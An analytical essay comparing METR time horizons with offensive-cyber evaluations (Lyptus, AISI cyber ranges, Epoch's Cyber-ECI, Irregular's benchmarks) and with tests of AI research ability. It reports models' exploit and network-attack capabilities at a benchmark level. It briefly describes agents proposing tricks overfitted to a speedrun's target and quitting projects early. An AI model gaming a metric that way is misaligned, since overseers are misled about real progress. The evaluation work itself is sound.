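Peters and Jack Payne then planned a larger study to fix these problems. Peters noted that all his long tasks had been capture-the-flag challenges, which represent only a narrow part of real offensive work. He proposed adding repeated attempts, time estimates from a professional and tests based on real vulnerabilities. The resulting study, which the non-profit Lyptus Research published in 2026, used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks. Ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the human completion times.

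Lyptus found much longer horizons. Clark quotes 50% horizons of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 and 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026. Combined with the pilot's results, these figures would mean that cyber horizons grew 32-fold in eight months. But Lyptus's own doubling time since 2024 is 5.7 months, which implies less than threefold growth in eight months. On that trend, the best models of mid-2025 would have had horizons of around an hour, instead of the pilot's six minutes.

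Most of the difference therefore probably comes from measurement. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, lists the human times it used for each benchmark. Five of the seven benchmarks were also in the pilot:

| Benchmark | Human times in the pilot | Human times in the Lyptus study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (very short terminal tasks) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
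| NL2Bash (turning instructions into commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' hacking challenges) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university competitions) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| CyBench (international competitions) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

Lyptus may have picked different tasks from each benchmark, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable. Still, the hardest beginners' challenges counted as ten minutes of work in the pilot, while the Lyptus times for the same set go up to 41 minutes, and longer human times lengthen every model's horizon.

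The human times for short tasks increased by a larger factor than those for long tasks, which also slows the measured growth rate, because old models' horizons lengthen more than new models' do. This is a likely reason why Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, while the pilot found five months over nearly the same range of models. METR's doubling time for software tasks since 2019 is seven months, so cyber ability grew faster than software ability according to the pilot and more slowly according to Lyptus. The change in human times alone might account for this reversal.

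Since 2024, METR's 50% horizons have doubled every 89 days on TH1.1, about twice as fast as Lyptus's. AISI's comparison at 80% success shows almost no difference between cyber and software growth rates. Lyptus's times are better than the pilot's but not clearly better than AISI's, so the evidence is consistent with cyber horizons growing either somewhat more slowly than software horizons or at about the same rate.

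### How many tokens the model may use

Token budgets also affect how horizons compare across domains. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the limit to ten million. This 3.4-fold increase equals about ten months of progress at Lyptus's doubling time.

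The 10.5-hour estimate is uncertain for two reasons. First, the longest task in the study takes people about 6.8 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, so Lyptus had to extend the fitted curve beyond its data.

The same summary also reports that Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. A model that fails by bad luck then gets another chance, while one that succeeds by good luck keeps its success. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p*, and a second attempt follows every failure, the chance of succeeding at least once is

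$$1-(1-p)^2$$

If attempts were independent, a second attempt would raise a 29% chance of success to about 50%. On a curve with METR's average slope, tasks on which a model succeeds 29% of the time are about 2.8 times as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. The second attempt could therefore lengthen the horizon about 2.8-fold even if the extra tokens didn't help. But a model's repeated attempts at a task usually have the same result, so the effect is probably much smaller. Rerunning the failures with the old token limit would be an easy way to check.

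Agents do better on cyber tasks when they can use more tokens. AISI reports that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on its suite are so high that it can't calculate horizons. On cyber ranges, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably improve beyond that.

AISI limits the budget so that it can compare models over time, which is sensible but affects the comparison with software. METR gave models enough computing on its original tasks for their performance to level off, so its software horizons are close to the best a model can do with the given tools. The cyber horizons from AISI and Lyptus measure what a model can do on a small budget. A horizon measured near a model's best performance would be more relevant to an attacker with money to spend.

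A fixed limit may also make progress look slower than it is. AISI found that recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so the limit lowers their scores more than older models' scores. Without it, cyber horizons might be doubling faster than every 4.7 or 5.7 months, and perhaps faster than software horizons.

### Models with both horizons

A direct comparison needs models with both a software horizon and a cyber horizon measured at the same success rate. Lyptus's headline results provide three such models at 50%, and AISI's tests of Mythos Preview add a lower bound at 80%. The ratios in the last column come from dividing the published figures; METR, Lyptus and AISI have not published these ratios themselves.

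| Model | Success rate | METR horizon | Cyber horizon | Cyber divided by METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50% | 2 seconds | about 30 seconds (Lyptus) | 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 5.8 hours | 3.1 hours (Lyptus) | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | about 12 hours | 3.2 hours (Lyptus) | 0.27 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | 3.1 hours | probably over 8 hours (AISI) | probably over 2.6 |

(GPT-2's software horizon comes from METR's original suite. The bound for Mythos Preview assumes that a model that always solves the tasks of eight hours and more would also do well on the shorter ones.)

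Opus 4.6's widely quoted 12-hour horizon was measured on software tasks. Its horizon on hacking tasks was about a quarter as long, below METR's entire confidence interval for the 12-hour figure. A safety team that applied that figure to hacking would have overestimated the model. In February 2026, the best models' cyber horizon was slightly shorter than the software horizon of GPT-5 (3.6 hours), which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

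But the token limit could explain all of this gap. If Opus 4.6 gained as much from ten million tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did, its cyber horizon would be about 11 hours, almost the same as its software horizon. Codex would have a ratio of 1.8 instead of 0.53. The ratio for Opus 4.6 therefore isn't evidence that the model is worse at hacking than at other software work. But its software horizon was still a poor guide to its result on this cyber test with this token budget, which is a problem for anyone predicting test results, whatever the cause.

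No single ratio converts software horizons to cyber horizons across the table. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the software horizon grew by 14.4 doublings and the cyber horizon by 8.6, so each doubling on METR's tasks went with about 0.6 of a doubling on Lyptus's. A formula based on that relationship would fit better than a fixed ratio, but it would rest almost entirely on how Lyptus timed the few-second tasks that GPT-2 could do. Mythos Preview has a much longer horizon on cyber tasks than on METR's, the opposite of Opus 4.6. AISI and Lyptus use different tasks and completion times from different people, so we can't tell how much of that contrast comes from the models.

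### Which model is ahead

The three models with 50% horizons from Lyptus rank in the same order on both measures, so the rank correlation is 1. This is weak evidence that the measures agree, because two random orderings of three models would match one time in six, and GPT-2 would come last on any test with two models released more than six years later.

The remaining two models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, were released at about the same time. METR estimates that Opus 4.6 has twice the time horizon of Codex, though the intervals overlap. Lyptus puts them six minutes apart, far too little to call either one better at hacking. In a July 2026 comparison, AISI also treats the two as about equal. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed comparably to both on 70 of its narrow cyber tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. Lyptus and AISI used different tasks and both found the models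 close on hacking, so METR's twofold difference would not have helped anyone choose which one needed stricter safeguards.

The leading model can differ between parts of the same study. Doroshenko's newsletter of benchmark results lists Opus 4.6 first on the InterCode-CTF part of the Lyptus tests and GPT-5.3 Codex first on the NL2Bash part, each with a score of 100%. These tasks are among the easiest, so small differences on them probably mean little, but they show that the overall ranking of two similar models depends on how many tasks come from each source.

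Which model has the longest horizon also depends on the success rate. When METR first measured Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was the longest METR had published. But its 80% horizon was below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a LessWrong post. Someone using METR's horizons to decide which model to test first on cyber tasks would have picked a different model at each success rate.

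The Decoder reports that all of Lyptus's data are public, so a better test of the ranking is possible. Clark lists 15 models in the study, and METR has measured at least six of them: GPT-2, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. With only six models, a rank correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the two rankings would again easily agree on GPT-2. The order of the other five would be more informative because they were released within ten months of one another. It would be even more informative if the researchers first removed the hacking tasks from METR's suite and gave every model the same token budget on both sets.

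## Cyber benchmark scores compared with general capability

Few models have a cyber time horizon, but many have scores on hacking benchmarks, so these scores allow a broader comparison with general ability. Each benchmark has its own scale, so the same model could score 90% on beginners' challenges and 10% on simulated company networks. Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, the version of its capabilities index (ECI) that uses only cybersecurity results, combines these scores on a common scale. If a model's Cyber-ECI is higher than its general ECI, the model is better at hacking than its other results suggest.

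### How Epoch builds the Cyber-ECI

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general ones and fits the index's usual curve to all of them together, which puts every benchmark on one scale. It then keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

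Suppose two cyber benchmarks have difficulties of 145 and 155, and both have a slope of 0.12 per index point. A model with a capability of 150 should score 65% on the easier one and 35% on the harder one. If a model with a general ECI of 150 instead scores 77% and 50%, those scores fit a cyber capability of 155, five points above its general ECI.

Epoch requires at least two results in a domain before it gives a model a score. It estimates the uncertainty by drawing random samples from each model's results, with repeats allowed, and refitting the model's capability each time. For a model with only two results, half of these samples contain the same benchmark twice, so its uncertainty interval is rough.

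The Cyber-ECI can't show whether hacking ability has grown faster than general ability. Suppose every model's hacking ability *K* depends on its general capability *C* through *K* = *aC* + *b*, so that hacking improves *a* times as fast. On a cyber benchmark with difficulty *d* and slope *α*, the expected score is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha(K-d)\big)=\sigma\Big(\alpha a\Big(C-\frac{d-b}{a}\Big)\Big)$$

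The two sides always give the same score, so the joint fit absorbs *a* into the benchmark's slope and returns *C*, whether hacking ability grew twice as fast as general ability or half as fast. A single model whose hacking ability is *e* units above the line still gets a Cyber-ECI about *e*/*a* points above its general ECI. The index can therefore identify models that are unusually strong at hacking, but evidence on long-run growth has to come from other measures, such as horizons in hours.

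### Mythos Preview's lead over the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and compares recent models with a straight-line trend since early 2025. It estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

The seven-month lead is large, equivalent to a time horizon about three times as long as expected. Epoch scales the Cyber-ECI to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, which has been about 14 points a year, so seven months is worth about eight points. METR's time horizon doubles with every five points. The ends of the interval correspond to horizons about 1.6 and 8 times as long as expected.

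A model that is ahead of the trend over time in cyber may be ahead in every other area too, so its cyber lead may partly reflect general ability. *How good is Mythos?*, a Substack post, puts Mythos Preview a month or two ahead of trend on average across many high-quality benchmarks, and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a software test. Together with Epoch's estimate, this suggests that general ability explains only a small part of the cyber lead.

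The same post disagrees with Epoch about hacking, though, finding Mythos Preview on trend or a few weeks ahead, and essentially tied with GPT-5.5. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says that the cyber capabilities of current models follow a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump.

Much of this disagreement probably arose because people tested different checkpoints of Mythos Preview. Some testers had an early internal version, while Anthropic gave its partners a stronger one in April 2026. Epoch finds the early version very close to GPT-5.5, and Epoch's seven-month estimate applies only to the April version. Scores on several of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were also close to the maximum, which further hid the difference.

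The distinction also affects comparisons with time horizons, because METR measured an early version of Mythos Preview. If METR and Epoch mean roughly the same checkpoint by "early", the same model was modestly above both the software and cyber trends. METR has no horizon for the version with the seven-month lead. Epoch has no general ECI for the early version, so nobody can calculate that version's cyber residual directly.

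An earlier jump in cyber scores is harder to explain this way. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, GPT-5 scored 27% on one of OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later. Codex-Max's 50% time horizon was at most about twice GPT-5's, because Claude Opus 4.5 later set a METR record with a horizon 2.1 times GPT-5's. At METR's average slope, doubling the horizon should have raised the score to about 41%, or about 45% after allowing for the 12 attempts per challenge that OpenAI usually gives a model on this kind of test. The score therefore rose much more than the change in horizon would predict, although different elicitation might explain part of the gain.

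### Exploiting and finding vulnerabilities

An attacker needs different skills to find a weakness in a system and to develop an exploit, which is a way of using the weakness to do something unauthorised. The evidence for a jump is much better for exploit development than for finding weaknesses.

Most of Mythos Preview's lead on the Cyber-ECI comes from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench. ExploitBench has 41 known vulnerabilities in a web browser's JavaScript engine, and ExploitGym has 898 in several kinds of software. Both give the model a description of the vulnerability, so they mainly test exploitation. ExploitBench also gives partial credit, so it can distinguish between models that can't complete an exploit. In SCONE-Bench, models try to find and exploit flaws in 405 smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Mythos Preview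 exploited every one it tried, so this test gives only a lower bound on its ability.

The maximum possible score on such tests is uncertain. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch that only about 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities can be exploited in the way that counts as success, so Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score. Epoch reports that its results hold for any assumed maximum of 50% or more.

When Epoch published its analysis in June 2026, no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find vulnerabilities in source code. The closest was an internal Anthropic test in which models look for flaws in open-source software and then try to exploit them. Claude Opus 4.8 caused at least a crash in 61.5% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Claude Mythos 5 in 80%. Because the test also rewards exploitation, the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from getting better at finding flaws.

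Tests by security companies suggest a real but smaller advance in finding vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that XBOW, an offensive security firm, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it also had the source code. XBOW's chart shows about 11 finds per miss for Mythos Preview and roughly 7.5 for GPT-5.5. These ratios correspond to success rates of about 92% and 88%, a narrower gap than the chart suggests. XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost.

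Results on well-tested code were even more modest. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, along with four false positives. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding issues than those tools. AISLE, a startup, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic presented as examples of Mythos Preview's ability. However, recognising a flaw may be easier than locating it in a large program.

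Companies disclosed many more vulnerabilities after they began using Mythos Preview, but they also spent more on looking for them. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantages lie more in fewer false positives and better judgement of how serious a flaw is.

Many agents can search different parts of a program for vulnerabilities in parallel, and each needs only a short time. Time horizons might therefore be worse at predicting whether agents can find vulnerabilities than whether they can build exploits, which often depends on a long series of successful steps.

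### AISI's cyber ranges

Cyber ranges test whether a model can put such skills together. "The Last Ones", a range built by AISI, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, its later post on cyber horizons, and a chart that The Decoder reproduces:

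| Model | Average steps, The Last Ones (of 32) | Full attacks, The Last Ones | Full attacks, Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The early version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have almost the same results, as they do on Epoch's index. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones, but with only ten attempts each, two equally good models would get results at least as far apart as 6 and 3 by chance more than a third of the time. The difference between the versions is more credible because it also appears on Cooling Tower and in Epoch's wider set of tests.

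These results also allow a rough check on time horizons. With a 12-hour horizon and METR's average slope, Opus 4.6 should complete a 20-hour task like The Last Ones about 39% of the time, but it never did. Even at the bottom of METR's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, the formula predicts 24%. For the early version of Mythos Preview, a horizon of at least 16 hours implies a success rate of at least 45%, but the actual rate was 30%. The horizons overpredicted success in both cases. But ten failures on this one task are much weaker evidence than failures on ten different tasks.

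A small token budget is less likely to explain these shortfalls than it is to explain the gap between Opus 4.6's software and cyber horizons, because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Budgets still affect how far apart models appear, since GPT-4o stopped improving well before ten million tokens, while the newest models were still improving at 100 million. In a separate study, AISI found that raising computing limits also changed how fast frontier models seemed to improve.

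The number of attempts also affects scores. OpenAI has 15 internal cyber ranges and, according to Epoch AI, records whether a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. If attempts were independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each would pass a range 81% of the time. A model can therefore have a high pass rate on OpenAI's ranges even if it usually fails on a single attempt, so these pass rates aren't comparable with AISI's success rates.

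### Scores of zero on CyScenarioBench

CyScenarioBench, a private benchmark from the security company Irregular, also tests whole attacks. A run counts only if the model completes it. Epoch lists results from several developers and confirmed with Irregular that they are comparable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds two OpenAI models:

| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
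| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

Time horizons would have predicted most of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench. METR estimated a horizon of 3.7 hours for Gemini 3 Pro and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. If success on the benchmark followed METR's average slope, Mythos Preview's score of 29.2% would imply at most about 10% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model with a 10% chance of solving each of the benchmark's ten scenarios would fail all of them about a third of the time if it had one attempt at each. More attempts would make a score of zero less likely, but not by much if attempts at the same scenario usually have the same outcome.

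Muse Spark's zero is more surprising. Meta released the model in April 2026, the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so their release dates can't explain the gap. METR's slope and five index points per doubling imply that a model should score as low as 5% only if its general ECI is about 17 points below Mythos Preview's, which is more than a year of progress. Muse Spark may be worse at hacking than its general ability suggests, but refusals or poor elicitation can also produce a zero.

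These predictions would be too high if CyScenarioBench has a steeper curve than METR's tasks, which is likely because it gives no credit for partial attacks. AISI's results show that this kind of scoring can exaggerate the gap between models. On The Last Ones, the early version of Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 50%. When only full attacks counted, they scored 30% and 0%, even though Opus 4.6 had some of the relevant ability.

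The same effect can make steady progress look sudden. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, success on easy and medium tasks rose steadily over 18 months, while success on hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise partly to better agent software and training data, so better reasoning may not explain all of it.

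Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark both scored 0% on these scenarios, well below Mythos Preview. Epoch AI warns that scores near 0% separate models poorly, so these results don't show how far below Mythos Preview the two models were, or which of them was better.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview sooner than a seven-month lead would suggest. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two models are about two points apart on CyScenarioBench. They are also close on ExploitBench. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* gives OpenAI's figures as 73.5% for Sol and 74.2% for Mythos Preview. Sol must therefore have been well above the old trend too, at least on these tests, which makes it less likely that Mythos Preview was a one-off.

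GPT-6 Astra, released in September, then more than doubled Sol's score on CyScenarioBench, from 27% to 59%, and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. With the slope used above, that gain equals about 11 index points, or nearly ten months of general progress, and it took less than three months. If the benchmark's true slope were twice as steep, the gain would equal about five months of progress, which would still be faster than the general trend.

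Irregular also tested both models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted weakness. Many of them require the model to find a new vulnerability, so the set partly fills the gap that Epoch noted in June. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
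| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol's success rate didn't fall from the easy challenges to the hard ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Below the elite level, then, experts' difficulty ratings were poor predictors of which challenges the models would find harder. Estimated human completion times might be no better, and if so, a time horizon calculated from them would mean little.

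AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, went from too hard to too easy in one model generation. It simulates a company network with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts.

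A setup error helped the models. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that it gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. We can't tell from the perfect scores whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes are consistent with any true success rate above about 72%. GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper, though, with the median successful run costing $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

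A perfect score can also reflect answers in the model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned about this contamination, so it built a replacement test from 20 vulnerabilities that became public more recently. Astra scored 39% on the new test, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy noze. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Astra still scored much higher than Sol on the new test, and that comparison is more useful for judging progress.

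Even with Astra, some cyber skills improved much more than others. Irregular's Atomic Challenges test separate skills in short, well-defined tasks. Average success rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra in vulnerability research and exploitation, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks. In evasion (avoiding detection), it barely changed, from 51% to 52%. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model could do very well on them without improving at evasion.

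## Tests of AI research ability

AI research is partly engineering, such as writing training code and running it on graphics processors, and partly deciding what to try and when to give up on it. METR's time horizon suite consists mostly of engineering tasks and includes the seven problems of RE-Bench, an AI research test. Models with longer horizons should therefore do better on the engineering side of research, but there is less reason to expect them to choose better experiments.

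### Problems with a clear score

In RE-Bench, agents and human experts work on the same machine learning problems under the same limits, and software scores the results. METR (2026) cites RE-Bench and a later test, PaperBench, to show that agents in 2024 and 2025 typically did better than humans on small budgets and worse on large ones.

The time horizon counts each RE-Bench problem as eight hours of human work. Passing one is weak evidence of how well an agent would do on longer research, because an agent that improves quickly and then gets stuck could pass at eight hours and still be far behind a person who keeps going for a week.

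Anthropic tests how much models can speed up language model training, and the results can be compared directly with horizons. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the speed-up in Donahue's figures grew 2.1-fold, while METR's 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold. From Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the speed-up grew 1.5-fold, to about 52 times the original speed, and the horizon grew at least 1.3-fold.

Scores and horizons rose at about the same pace on this task. The match could easily be a coincidence, because it is based on only three models from one developer and there is no particular reason why doubling a speed-up should be as hard as doubling a horizon. Opus 4.6 also did worse than Opus 4.5 on three of the other four tasks in the same set.

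A 52-fold speed-up is also possible only if the original code is far from optimal. METR warns that agents may find good solutions to "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily. To test this, METR needed a problem on which people had already made most of the easy improvements.

### Improving code that experts have already improved

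Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the training time of a small language model from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026, through 82 successive records. In METR's test, each of the six models started from record 78 and had 32 graphics processors. A run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including experiments.

To calculate a model's expenditure horizon, METR compares its speed-up with what people achieve for the same money. If *A*(*B*) is the percentage speed-up that an agent gets from spending *B* dollars, and *c* is what people have to spend for each 1%, the expenditure horizon *B*\* satisfies

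$$A(B^*)=\frac{B^*}{c}$$

Below this budget the agent is the better buy, and above it the human is.

The main difficulty is estimating *c*. METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors about six of their records, which took roughly 140 hours and produced a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the human effort behind the other records from their code and discussions. The model's estimates for those first six records were about 37% too low in total, so METR scaled its estimates up. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

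METR found expenditure horizons of zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains were only noise. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, at $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300.

METR recalculated the horizons of these two models for a lower and a higher human cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost also gives the speed-up the agent had reached at that budget:

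| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speed-up at that budget | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speed-up at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

The horizons vary greatly with the assumed cost of human work, and GPT-5.5 leads if that cost is low. The speed-ups vary less. Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.3% with its first $3,300 and gained almost nothing from the rest of its budget, whereas under METR's central estimate, people spending $10,000 would expect a 4% speed-up. RE-Bench showed the same pattern on much easier problems with much older models.

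The central estimate may well be too low. METR did not count about 500 hours that one of the contributors spent over the year thinking about the contest and talking to other participants. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the two contributors reported on average for the six records in the interviews. If the true human cost were $5,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8 would have an expenditure horizon of roughly $7,000.

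Other features of the test also put the agents at a disadvantage. Record 78 already contained some improvements made by AI, so the improvements that agents find most easily may already have been made. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks better software would have reduced wasted spending on them, but doubts that this would have raised the largest speed-up the agents reached.

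METR explains the early plateau with an "apple-picking" model. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it finds those quickly and then stops making progress, like a picker who can reach only the lower branches. Running the same agent again doesn't help much, because it finds mostly the same improvements. A person works more slowly but can also find the kinds that the agent misses.

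The agents' ideas fit this description. The maintainer called their changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training program, mostly with different combinations of settings. Its best idea was to reorganise how the program loads data, which it found by measuring where the program lost time. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by shortening the training schedule and giving more of it to the final stage. Both also proposed tricks tuned so closely to the contest's target that the maintainer would reject them. He judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's could go into the project, which leaves gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%.

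The two human contributors described a different process, in which they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Carrying out an idea that worked was usually quick, and took ten minutes for one late record. Each contributor spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records combined, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

Time horizons correctly rank the two models that can be compared. GPT-5, with a horizon of 3.6 hours, achieved nothing, while GPT-5.2, with a horizon of 5.9 hours, had a positive expenditure horizon. A person needs 16 hours to achieve a 1% speed-up. At METR's average slope, GPT-5 would have about a one in five chance of completing a task of that length, so its failure is not very surprising, although it had many chances over five days. However, one could not have predicted from the time horizons that even the better agents would stop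 improving so early.

### Tasks that need judgement

In the speedrun, researchers can tell whether an idea worked by timing it, but much of research has no such check. Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks related to AI research that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

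These failures may have different causes. Designing a good evaluation can take a researcher days or weeks, so a model might fail because the task is long. Length is a less likely explanation for the failure to score philosophical arguments, since a person can score a short one in minutes. People often disagree about these arguments, so a model's result depends on whose scores count as correct. Scoring arguments is also less closely related to AI research than designing evaluations is.

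Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied judgement in more detail in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded what the agents wrote.

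This is more informative than sending AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, which other groups have tried. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Generating a paper is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the accepted ones.

One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector for when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was made for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional credit to spend on experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

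The agents did better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They got past every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them. The collaborators had underestimated this ability. Before the experiments, 9 of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix. The rejections surprised them less, since their median estimate of the chance of a grade of at least "weak accept" was 30%.

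Both authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but the agents had trouble choosing between them. In the personas project, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first, dropped the others and stopped exploring after five hours. In the other project, the agent tried several ways to build the detector in small experiments. When they failed, it argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

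A copy of the model also reviewed the agents' drafts, without access to anything else, and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its reviews identified many of the flaws that the human authors later raised, including the hand-picked data. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

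Some of these failures come more from the length of the projects than from poor judgement. The agents gradually stopped following instructions they had acknowledged at the start, and both papers exceeded the page limit. The agents also could not judge how much they could do in the time left. Kirgis and colleagues point out that in another test, PostTrainBench, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early, and METR's speedrun software also pushed agents to keep working. A time horizon measured on very long tasks might capture such weaknesses, whatever the tasks are about.

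The team repeated the detector project with a different model and different software, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same problems. Sol made a different mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. But it found a real dataset in which the data had changed, whereas the earlier agent had mostly created such changes artificially.

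Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which might have encouraged the weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. Kapoor, one of the study's two lead authors, is also the outside expert whom Newsroom America quotes as unsurprised by METR's results on open-ended tasks, so his comment is not independent confirmation.

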